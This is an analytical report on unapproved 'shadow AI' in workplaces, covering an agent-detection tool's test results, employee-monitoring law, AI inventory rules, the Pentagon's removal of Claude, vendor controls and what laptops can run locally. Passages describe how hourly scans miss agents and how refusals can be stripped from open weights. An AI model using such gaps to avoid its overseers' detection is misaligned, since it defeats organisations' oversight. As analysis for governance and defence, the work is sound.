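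Agent Detector made no errors when each program was scored by the majority of its five runs, but that result overstates its reliability. It detected two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results on the same test. One version wrongly flagged a harmless program and the next missed four agents, so success on those five programs mainly shows that the corrections worked. The scans also ran seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was fresh, whereas Agent Detector normally scans once an hour.

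The scoring was generous too. Agent Detector classes a program as a "probable agent" if it contacts a model and runs commands. This rule caught 10 of the 12, no more than the broader behavioural rule. The other two counted as detected because Agent Detector detected their contact with a model. It also detected such contact by a program that only queried a model and had no tools, but this didn't count as a false alarm because the program was one of the AI components.

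The test also included only 12 agents. Agent Detector caught them all, but the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00. The test therefore doesn't quite rule out that it misses a quarter of agents, although it would then have had only about a 3% chance of catching all 12. By the same method, no false alarms among nine harmless programs is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about a third. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run Agent Detector, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

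Canale and Soulis acknowledge these problems and don't claim to have ranked the methods. But their test supports the narrower point that checking the remote service can distinguish agents from twins that simple behavioural rules confuse with them.

### What an hourly scan misses

Real agents don't keep their connections open all the time. To imitate this, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned the laptop 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 scans, or 38%, and classified it as a probable agent in only four.

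A 38% chance of detection per scan becomes much higher over repeated scans if someone uses the agent regularly. If the analyst's agent is active during one scan each weekday and the scans are independent, the chance of detecting it at least once in a week is 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%. However, it is unknown whether real agents resemble the synthetic one, which used a service that is easy to recognise.

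The agent contacted Anthropic's service, which has a published range of addresses used for nothing else. Many other AI services share addresses with unrelated websites. To identify those services, Agent Detector relies on a temporary Windows record of the service names that the laptop has recently looked up. The entries soon expire, and after that Agent Detector can't tell from the address whether the laptop is connected to an AI service or an unrelated website.

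The researchers measured how quickly this happens with four such services, testing each three times. All 12 connections stayed open for the full six minutes, but Agent Detector could not attribute any of them after 295 seconds. It could attribute the connection to OpenAI's service for 55 seconds in one attempt, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that holds a single connection open. Agent Detector did better when agents kept reconnecting, since each new connection can renew the record. It then attributed the connection in 25 of the 31 scans that found one open.

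Continuous monitoring would avoid much of this problem, and ordinary security software can already log each process and connection as it starts. The research tool *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also links what a model tells an agent to do with what the computer then does. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to later actions, such as when an agent leaves instructions in a file and a different program carries them out. It slows the computer by less than 8% on average. But both tools read the decrypted messages between agent and model, which makes them far more intrusive than a scan that records only which service a program contacted.

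No software on a work laptop can detect an agent that runs entirely in the cloud or on a personal device. In the test, Agent Detector also missed agents that ran very briefly, in an isolated environment on the laptop, or through an intermediary not in its catalogue. Canale and Soulis designed the program to detect agents run by well-meaning employees, who they think account for most unapproved use, and don't expect it to catch people who deliberately hide an agent.

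### What commercial tools cover

Microsoft's tools for finding agents on laptops show how new this market is. At launch on 1 May, they covered only OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). The feature was still in preview in late August. By then, Microsoft's "Shadow AI" page for administrators could show seven agents, but administrators could block only OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft lists 23 agents and extensions that its Defender security software can discover, including the main coding assistants. Defender can also block malicious instructions before an agent acts on them, but Microsoft lists only Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot as supported for this protection.

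Somebody also has to check the results, because Microsoft lists these agents in an inventory but doesn't send alerts about them. In an independent analyst's report, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) called the list of supported tools "currently quite short" in June, but thought it included those that most organisations would want to find. Companies that use another vendor's security software on their laptops can't use the discovery feature.

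Other vendors offer similar products. Bitdefender's tool lists the AI assistants, local model programs and MCP servers on Windows machines and scores their settings for risk, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026). Tanium's *Detecting and Remediating Unauthorized AI Tools* describes combining process and network evidence, which might catch more than a list of installed products. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about detecting agents that aren't products.

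The evidence that detection tools work comes almost entirely from the companies that sell them. Adebayo (2026) reports in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that four in five of the AI tools observed by Reco, a security vendor, had no IT oversight. Canale and Soulis cite Snyk's research on its own customers, which found that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's "real AI footprint".

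Such figures are good evidence that a company that buys a discovery tool will find things it didn't know about, but they can't show how much the tool misses, because a vendor can count only what it has found. A customer could measure this by installing test agents, including a few home-made ones, on volunteers' laptops and checking how many the tool reports. The test would be cheap, but independent results of that kind are hard to find.

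The premise that detection can't close the gap without an unacceptable burden looks weak for well-known products on managed laptops. One Agent Detector scan takes about 0.15 seconds, and hourly scans use less than ten seconds of processor time a day. Installed products also leave traces when nobody is using them, so the timing of a scan matters less. The premise is much stronger for home-made scripts and personal devices, where the evidence disappears quickly or can't be accessed. These harder cases will become more common if agents leave behind as many scripts as Canale and Soulis assume in their model.

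### What the law lets an employer monitor

How much detection is acceptable also depends on employees' privacy. Software that reports which employee runs which program is workplace monitoring, and its results are personal data under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Canale and Soulis, a company would normally justify the monitoring by its legitimate interest in securing its systems. It can't rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. The company must collect no more than it needs, tell employees what it collects, and assess the effects on them in advance if the monitoring is likely to put their rights at high risk.

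Agent Detector doesn't record prompts, file contents or passwords, but an hourly record of active agents still builds up into a timeline of when someone uses one. Canale and Soulis therefore treat decisions about how long to keep the findings and who may see them as part of designing the system.

In France, an employer may not collect personal information about employees with a device it hasn't told them about. Companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing a means of monitoring. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. Microsoft's deployment guidance says that "end users are not notified or affected" by its scans. A French employer could presumably still run them, but it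 would have to tell its staff separately beforehand.

German works councils can have a right of co-determination, which means an employer needs their agreement. A dispute over ChatGPT shows how this right relates to monitoring. The employer's published guidelines allowed staff to use AI tools in a browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. According to Littler, the law firm that obtained the decision, the group works council wanted the employer to block ChatGPT. The Hamburg Labour Court rejected the council's application in January 2024. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because use was voluntary and took place only in the browser.

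The employer in the German case won because it couldn't see what its staff were doing. HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024) lists the conditions: staff used private accounts, no software was installed locally, and the employer neither monitored network traffic nor had an arrangement with OpenAI to obtain logs. An employer that later adds a traffic filter or a laptop scanner could no longer rely on that ruling and would probably need the works council's agreement. It could still ask employees to label work they produced with AI. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) reports that the court didn't count this as surveillance, because the information comes from the employee rather than the tool. But many employees are reluctant to disclose their AI use, so labels alone would miss some of it.

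How much privacy employees lose depends on what the employer wants to find out. An employer that wants to know which agents are on its laptops needs only the agents' names. *iboss launches free AI discovery service for firms* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a network service that can also track prompts, sessions and users, which is far more than an inventory requires. An employer that wants to know whether confidential data has left the company has a better reason to examine uploads, but it can still restrict who sees the details. In the Romanian study, the hospital's data protection officer gave the researchers only a yes or no for each nurse, and no log contents.

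### Whether to inform or block

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy, but it never blocks anything. The employee has to tick a box to close the window, which returns after every scan until the agent is gone.

Canale and Soulis defend this choice partly with the common argument that bans push use out of sight, but there is little evidence for it. Their better reasons are that many employees don't know the rules and may comply once they do, and that companies already have separate software for blocking programs and websites.

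False alarms are another reason to prefer a notice. If the detector mistakes the analyst's exchange-rate script for an agent, she can dismiss a notice with a click, but a block could stop the month's accounts. Blocking can also disrupt software that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's settings against OpenClaw restrict general-purpose components that many other programs use. *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* reports Microsoft's warning that these settings may interfere with legitimate applications and may still not stop every copy of OpenClaw.

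However, a notice does not stop an agent that is about to delete a folder. On laptops with access to payments or production systems, blocking a few named agents seems worth some disruption, particularly if the employer offers another way to do the work. Tanium's product can silently remove unapproved tools and send the user a message. This is quick, but it is risky if nobody first checks what the tool was doing, because a team may depend on it.

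Elsewhere, a notice is the more sensible first step, though an hourly one would soon irritate people. Employees may learn to tick the box without reading the notice, and Canale and Soulis accept that a recorded acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone read it. They haven't yet tested whether employees who see the notice stop using the agent.

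## Rules that require an organisation to list its AI

An organisation may have to account for unapproved AI tools even if it can't detect all of them. Some laws and standards explicitly require an AI inventory, while others impose duties that an organisation can carry out only for systems it knows about.

### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Applies to | Operative words or duties | Status in December 2026 |
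|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute, NIST | Organisations that choose to follow it | "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" | Voluntary |
| US federal use-case inventories | Civilian agencies | "prepare and maintain an inventory" of AI use cases | In force |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Organisations that want a certificate | "identify and document" the resources that AI systems need | Voluntary |
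| EU AI Act | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Oversee and monitor the system, and keep its logs | Most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act | Operators in 11 sectors | Register assets, manage risks, report cyber incidents | In force; does not single out AI |

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much effort to put into its AI inventory, so a spreadsheet could be enough. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, because an outside auditor checks the organisation before certifying it. But the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a software company can hold a valid certificate for its product team while its finance department uses AI outside the certificate's scope.

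In 2022, Congress required federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI for five years. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires them to update the inventory at least once a year and publish most of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The statute's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so an agency could comply with the law without listing an accounting package that gained an AI assistant through an update.

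These lists have contained mistakes even about AI that agencies chose themselves. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Agencies have probably improved since, but they are unlikely to do better with tools that employees have not told them about.

The EU AI Act doesn't require most companies to keep an inventory. But a company that uses a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to have a competent person oversee it, monitor how it works, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell employees before using it on them. It can't do any of this for a system it doesn't know about. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August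 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025.

Most shadow AI falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. An analyst who summarises supplier payments with a private chatbot may break data protection law and her contract, but the Act imposes few obligations on her or her employer.

Australia's law is the least specific about AI, though it may depend the most on knowing where AI runs. Operators register assets such as power stations and water networks. According to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, each operator must also maintain a risk management programme that covers cyber security, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. They argue that such laws are based on the assumption that an operator can identify its systems, observe what they do and name the person responsible.

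### Is the employer the deployer?

The AI Act places the duties that come with using AI on the "deployer", which it defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity. It is unclear whether a company is the deployer when one of its recruiters pastes 200 CVs into her private chatbot account and asks for a ranking, although the company has forbidden this.

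There is a good case that the company is the deployer. The recruiter is filling the company's vacancy, and a company can act only through people. If the company isn't the deployer, the recruiter presumably is, because her use is plainly professional. The Act would then require one employee to organise human oversight, keep logs and inform her colleagues' representatives, which legislators can hardly have intended. A company could also escape its duties by choosing not to find out what its staff were doing, and the applicants would lose their protection.

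Data protection law leads to the same conclusion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, generally considers an organisation responsible for what employees do with personal data on its behalf. An employee becomes responsible in her own right when she uses the data for her own purposes, for example to look up a neighbour. The recruiter was acting for the company's purposes, so the company would generally be responsible.

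The case against counting the company as a deployer starts from the words "under its authority", which would add very little if all work by employees counted. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission explains authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. A company that banned the chatbot has taken responsibility for neither. The guidelines add that employees are not deployers themselves when they follow an organisation's procedures under its control, but the recruiter was ignoring those procedures.

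The law often holds companies responsible for failing to supervise their staff, and the duty to keep logs already covers only logs under the deployer's control. A company would therefore have a weaker argument if it also objected that nobody can oversee a system they have never heard of.

The guidelines don't settle whether an employer is the deployer when an employee uses AI against its rules. The closest official answer concerned the Act's original duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI. The Commission said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should inform them of risks such as invented answers. It didn't make this depend on whether the company had approved ChatGPT, which slightly favours treating the employer as the deployer, but it probably had permitted use in mind.

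No court seems to have decided whether a company is the deployer of an AI tool that its staff use without approval. A company that knows about the use and says nothing probably is, because it could stop the use and benefits from it. The same is probably true of a company with no rule on AI use. An employer that bans the tool, offers another way to do the work and checks occasionally has the best argument that it is not the deployer. A ban that the employer doesn't enforce should do little to support that argument.

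Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, and vendors don't usually offer general chatbots as recruitment tools. But anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, with far heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. It is debatable whether the recruiter changed the chatbot's intended purpose by pasting CVs into it. If so, and if the recruiter's actions count as the company's, the company has become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it.

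Despite the delay to 2027, the Act already prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A team leader who runs recorded calls through a mood-detection app on her own account could trigger a fine of up to €35 million. If a company is liable, the maximum is 7% of its worldwide turnover when that is higher.

### Assurance erosion

Regulators have to rely mostly on documents to judge whether an organisation controls its technology. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term "assurance erosion" for what happens when those documents stop matching what employees do. The organisation may appear compliant, but it lacks the records that would show its oversight works.

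In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a water company asks a private chatbot to summarise 40 inspection reports, then uses the summary to decide which pumps can wait another year. The company's risk programme correctly names the maintenance system, its owner and its controls. The summary leaves out a warning about one of the pumps, which later fails. An investigator finds the maintenance plan and the 40 reports, but not the summary.

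The paper traces the problem to three causes. Data leaves through channels that the organisation doesn't monitor, approved software gains AI functions that nobody has assessed, and people bypass the procedures that would have created a record.

The term describes a plausible risk, but the study doesn't show how large it is. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers and did not compare any operator's compliance records with its employees' work. No interviewee reported a major incident. The records were also incomplete before AI, though the word "erosion" suggests they used to be better. For example, an engineer who phoned a former colleague for advice in 2015 left no trace of the call in the maintenance plan. AI makes such undocumented help much more common, and it sends the data to an outside company.

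A regulator could measure the gap with fairly little work. It could pick 50 documents that an operator had submitted as evidence, promise the people who wrote them that no one would be punished, ask which tools they had used, and compare their answers with the operator's records.

### What CB Financial reported

Duties to report incidents also depend on what an organisation notices. CB Financial Services, which owns Community Bank in Pennsylvania, notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission of an incident involving unauthorised AI on 11 May 2026. It used Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, where listed companies disclose material cybersecurity incidents. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026) calls this the first such filing connected with shadow AI.

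According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the bank learned on 5 May that someone had processed non-public customer information with an unauthorised AI-based application. Two days later its parent company, CB Financial, judged the incident material. Companies must file within four business days of that decision, and CB Financial filed in two.

In the central passage of the filing, reproduced on the website thrunt, the company wrote that the information disclosed included customers' names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The incident did not affect payment systems, core IT or customers' access to their accounts. The company considered the incident material "due to the volume and sensitive nature" of the information. Wilson Sonsini notes that the company did not name the application or say how many customers were involved.

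The filing is better evidence than most accounts of shadow AI, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But the lawyers say only that a bank employee was "presumably" responsible, and the passage gives no sign that anybody misused the data. It does show that one use of an unapproved tool can oblige a bank to notify its customers, regulators and investors within days.

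A bank that never noticed the tool would not have filed a report, so a rise in such reports, like the rise in IBM's figures, could come partly from better detection.

### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to find and remove one model, Anthropic's Claude. Removing a model tests an organisation's knowledge of its AI more severely than an audit does, because a single forgotten system leaves the removal incomplete.

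Claude was already widely used by then. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to create them.

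The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and set a six-month period for moving its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported.

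Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September.

### What the courts left standing

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a provisional ruling for the company in March and a final one on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order that kept contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

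The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation, refusing to suspend it in April and upholding it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

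The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

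The two rulings together make a contractor's search harder than Hegseth's original order did. A company that may use Claude for airliners but not for fighter jets has to know which project each use belongs to, and a programmer may work on both in one afternoon. If the company had to drop Anthropic altogether, it could cancel its accounts and block the service.

### Finding Claude and giving it up

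Most of the known delay came from people who knew where they were using Claude but didn't want to replace it. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Air Force Times. Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were replacing it as slowly as they could, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Developers didn't want to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

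Replacing it also took substantial work. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

That proved too pessimistic for Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that the Palantir work had moved "months ago". He estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department therefore seems to have missed its deadline, though not by much. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models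 and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). As a supplier, Sankar has an interest in a smooth transition, and he is not in a position to know about every office.

There is much less evidence about the search itself. The Pentagon ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it had no adequate list of its own. Anthropic couldn't provide one either. The Californian court treated as undisputed that the company can't directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

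The Washington court touched on the difficulty when it explained why Hegseth did not have to choose a milder measure. The majority held that he was entitled to make a clean break and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. This is a legal justification, not a finding that contractors had failed to trace their use. Even with a clean break, somebody still has to find every use, although the government no longer has to judge which ones are dangerous.

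Some uses of AI are much easier to find than others. A subscription appears on a bill, but a contractor may not know that a supplier's product sends requests to Claude. Code that Claude Code wrote last year runs without Claude, so a search of network traffic won't show that Claude wrote it. It is also unclear whether removing Claude should include rewriting that code.

Michael's 90% can't show how much the Pentagon overlooked, because it is presumably a share of the classified work that the department knew about. If the department had 100 known uses of Claude and 20 unknown ones, it would report 90% after moving 90 of them, although the true figure was 75%. It would later report 100% with 20 still running. Unknown uses are also least likely on classified networks, where staff can't simply sign up for a new service. No comparable figures seem to exist for unclassified systems or for contractors,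 where most of the unknown uses probably are. The Pentagon could get such figures for contractors by comparing what a sample of them declared with their network and billing records.

The order shows that a very large organisation can replace a model in the systems it knows about within roughly seven months, even when staff are reluctant. It is unknown whether the organisation also found the systems it had not known about. One US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, told Vincent in September that they paid for Claude privately and got as much work done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. The official did not say what the work was. If they used Claude for any government work without approval, that use was shadow AI, and moving every listed system to another model would not have stopped it.

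## What AI vendors can control, and what ends when a model runs locally

The Pentagon could not see the official who paid for Claude at home, but Anthropic had an account, a payment record and, at least for a while, the prompts. If the official had asked for something Anthropic forbids, the company could have blocked the answer or closed the account without knowing who the official worked for. Vendors can therefore control much of the shadow AI that employers miss, but only while they run the model.

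### Seven controls and who operates them

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon control models in use. It relies mostly on the companies' documentation for developers and businesses, so details may differ for personal chatbot accounts, where most shadow AI use occurs. The table shows what happens to each control when someone other than the vendor runs the model.

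| Control | Vendor runs its own model | Cloud host runs an open-weight model | Model runs on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity checks** | Vendor checks the account | Host checks its own customers | None |
| **Usage monitoring** | Vendor can read and log prompts | Host can, if it serves the model itself | None, unless the employer monitors the laptop |
| **Filters** | Vendor can block prompts and answers | Only if the host or customer adds them | Only if the user or employer adds them |
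| **Rate limits** | Vendor sets them | Host sets them, or the rented machine does | Only the speed of the laptop |
| **Account suspension** | Cuts off the model at once | Host can do it, but the customer can move elsewhere | No account to suspend |
| **Updates and withdrawal** | Reach every user | Host can replace its copy, but others remain | User decides; nobody can recall the file |
| **Trained refusals** | Present, and the vendor can strengthen them | Present unless someone removes them | Present unless someone removes them |

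Vendors often do only light identity checks. They know which account sent a request, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full customer checks that banks make. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in defined circumstances. OpenAI mainly goes by how much customers have paid, raising their usage limits at set amounts from $5 to $1,000. Google requires customers to consent to extra conditions before they can use a few powerful models, such as Claude Mythos.

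A developer can restrict an open-weight model in a similar way until it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave its new model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October it was the top open-weight model for cyber tasks in *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Now that the weights are public, Z.ai can no longer control who uses GLM-5.3, though it can still choose its own customers.

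Monitoring depends on what the vendor keeps. OpenAI stores developers' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for abuse, though approved customers can have it store nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days. An employer that finds out in June that someone pasted data in February may therefore be too late to get the details from the vendor, even if the vendor were willing to help. A cloud host that serves an open-weight model could keep the same kind of log, but the model's developer would have no right to see it.

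A filter is usually a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks those that break a rule. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers. Google lets business customers adjust how strictly it blocks four kinds of harmful content, but they can't adjust its filter for child abuse material. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and OpenAI offers a free one that a developer's program has to call. Amazon's and OpenAI's designs already rely on the customer's cooperation, so a home-made agent may run without these filters even when a vendor serves the model.

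Rate limits cap how much one account can do. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, and its highest allows 4,000. The finance analyst would never reach 50 by typing, and one agent working on her report probably wouldn't either. These limits are more useful against someone who tries to run hundreds of agents through one account.

Account suspension is the most important control vendors have over agents. An agent on the analyst's laptop needs the vendor's model to choose each action, so it stops mid-task if the vendor suspends her account, even though the vendor has no access to the laptop and her employer doesn't know the agent exists. Suspension does not stop an ordinary script that the agent has already scheduled, and the analyst could switch the agent to another vendor's model within minutes.

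Vendors can also change a model for everybody at once. If researchers find a way around a filter, the vendor can fix the filter overnight. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, but it doesn't have to find the model's users first, whereas the Pentagon had to find Claude's users when it removed Claude. A downloaded model file will run the same way in five years as it does now. Businesses often see this as an advantage, since nobody can take away or alter a model they have built on.

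Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, but people who hold the weights can often remove the refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Every other control needs someone to operate it, and AISI considers the loss of these controls permanent once the weights are public.

A cloud host that serves the model through its own interface can run the same checks and filters as a vendor, and these work even if someone has altered the model. A host that only rents out a server can do little more than shut that server off.

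### What Ansari's ratings leave out

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, including most of the controls above. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Two need a few years of engineering, two need basic research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, has no working version for this purpose.

The rating covers only whether the technology exists in a commercial product, not whether a regulator could trust the results. For example, the 15 include reporting safety test results, although a regulator would have to rely on the company to report them honestly. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

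Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, mainly because such a state would use its own computers, avoiding the platforms the mechanisms depend on.

The ratings leave out consumer hardware, which Ansari treats as a limit on their coverage. This omission matters for shadow AI because avoiding commercial platforms no longer takes the resources of a state. An analyst can avoid them just as completely by installing Ollama. All seven enforcement mechanisms, including filters, rate limits and suspension, are rated adequate against a person with few resources who runs a model, but that can be true only if the person uses a commercial platform. Ansari accepts that a model on a consumer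 machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring, and would rely on controls in the chips instead.

The 15 are best read as a count of what large vendors could do if a regulator asked. The review is useful for that purpose because it shows that regulators wouldn't have to wait for new technology.

### What a laptop can run

Whether leaving the platforms is practical depends first on memory. A model's parameters are numbers, and the computer has to hold all of them while the model runs. The space they take is roughly:

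memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. People who run models locally usually round each parameter to 4 bits, which shrinks that model to 15 GB but makes it slightly worse.

The blog post *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists models that fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which has 128 GB of memory, and gives their scores on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

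| Model (May 2026 or earlier) | Parameters | Formula at 4 bits | Actual size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 15 GB | 46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 17 GB | 39 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 19 GB | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 58.5 GB | 63 GB | 33 |

The real files are about a tenth larger than the formula predicts because they store some numbers at higher precision. The scores are for the uncompressed models, and rounding to 4 bits typically lowers them by one to three points. Two years earlier, the best model that fitted on such a laptop scored 10. The maximum memory hadn't changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from better models and better compression.

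Few employees have a laptop with 128 GB of memory. But the highest-scoring model in the table needs only 15 GB, so it would run on a machine with 32 GB. A common office laptop with 16 GB would need a smaller model, such as one with 8 billion parameters, which takes about 4 GB by the formula.

The computer also needs memory for the context, meaning everything the model is currently working with, such as the instructions, the files it has read and its own earlier output. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model stores a set of numbers in every layer. Suppose a model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer at two bytes each, which is realistic for this size:

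64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = about 0.26 MB per token

A context of 10,000 tokens then takes 2.6 GB, and one of 50,000 takes 13 GB, nearly as much as the model. Some newer designs need much less. Memory use is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because an agent adds the result of every action to its context. Long contexts also slow the model down. On recent MacBooks, output speed falls by 30% to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

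Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the parameters, since it has to read them again for every token. If the analyst's laptop reads 100 GB a second, a 15 GB model can produce at most about seven tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens while working out a problem would need 25 minutes. A "mixture of experts" model is faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.6 35B A3B has to keep all 35 billion in memory but uses only about 3 billion (1.5 GB) at a time, so the limit on the same laptop would be around 67 tokens a second, though actual speeds are lower than these limits.

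### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is a lag in time. An open-weight model with a four-month lag scores what the best closed model scored four months earlier.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was about three months. The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI also gives the gap as eight points and reports that the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, eight points take nearly seven months.

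The lag is similar or longer for cyber capabilities, which matter particularly because a vendor's filters would otherwise block many attacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such tasks when it came out in June, and found that it matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model but judged it "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. In October Epoch AI put the lag in cyber at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

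A single figure for the lag hides large differences between tasks. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed them at developing ways to exploit flaws. A model that lags by half a year can still be harmful. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

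But these leading models are far too large for an ordinary laptop. Even the older GLM-4.6 takes about 110 GB after severe compression. People who want the best open-weight models mostly have to use a cloud host or a company server, whose operator could still apply some of the controls.

Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a top gaming card costing less than $2,500 lagged by six to 12 months. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks.

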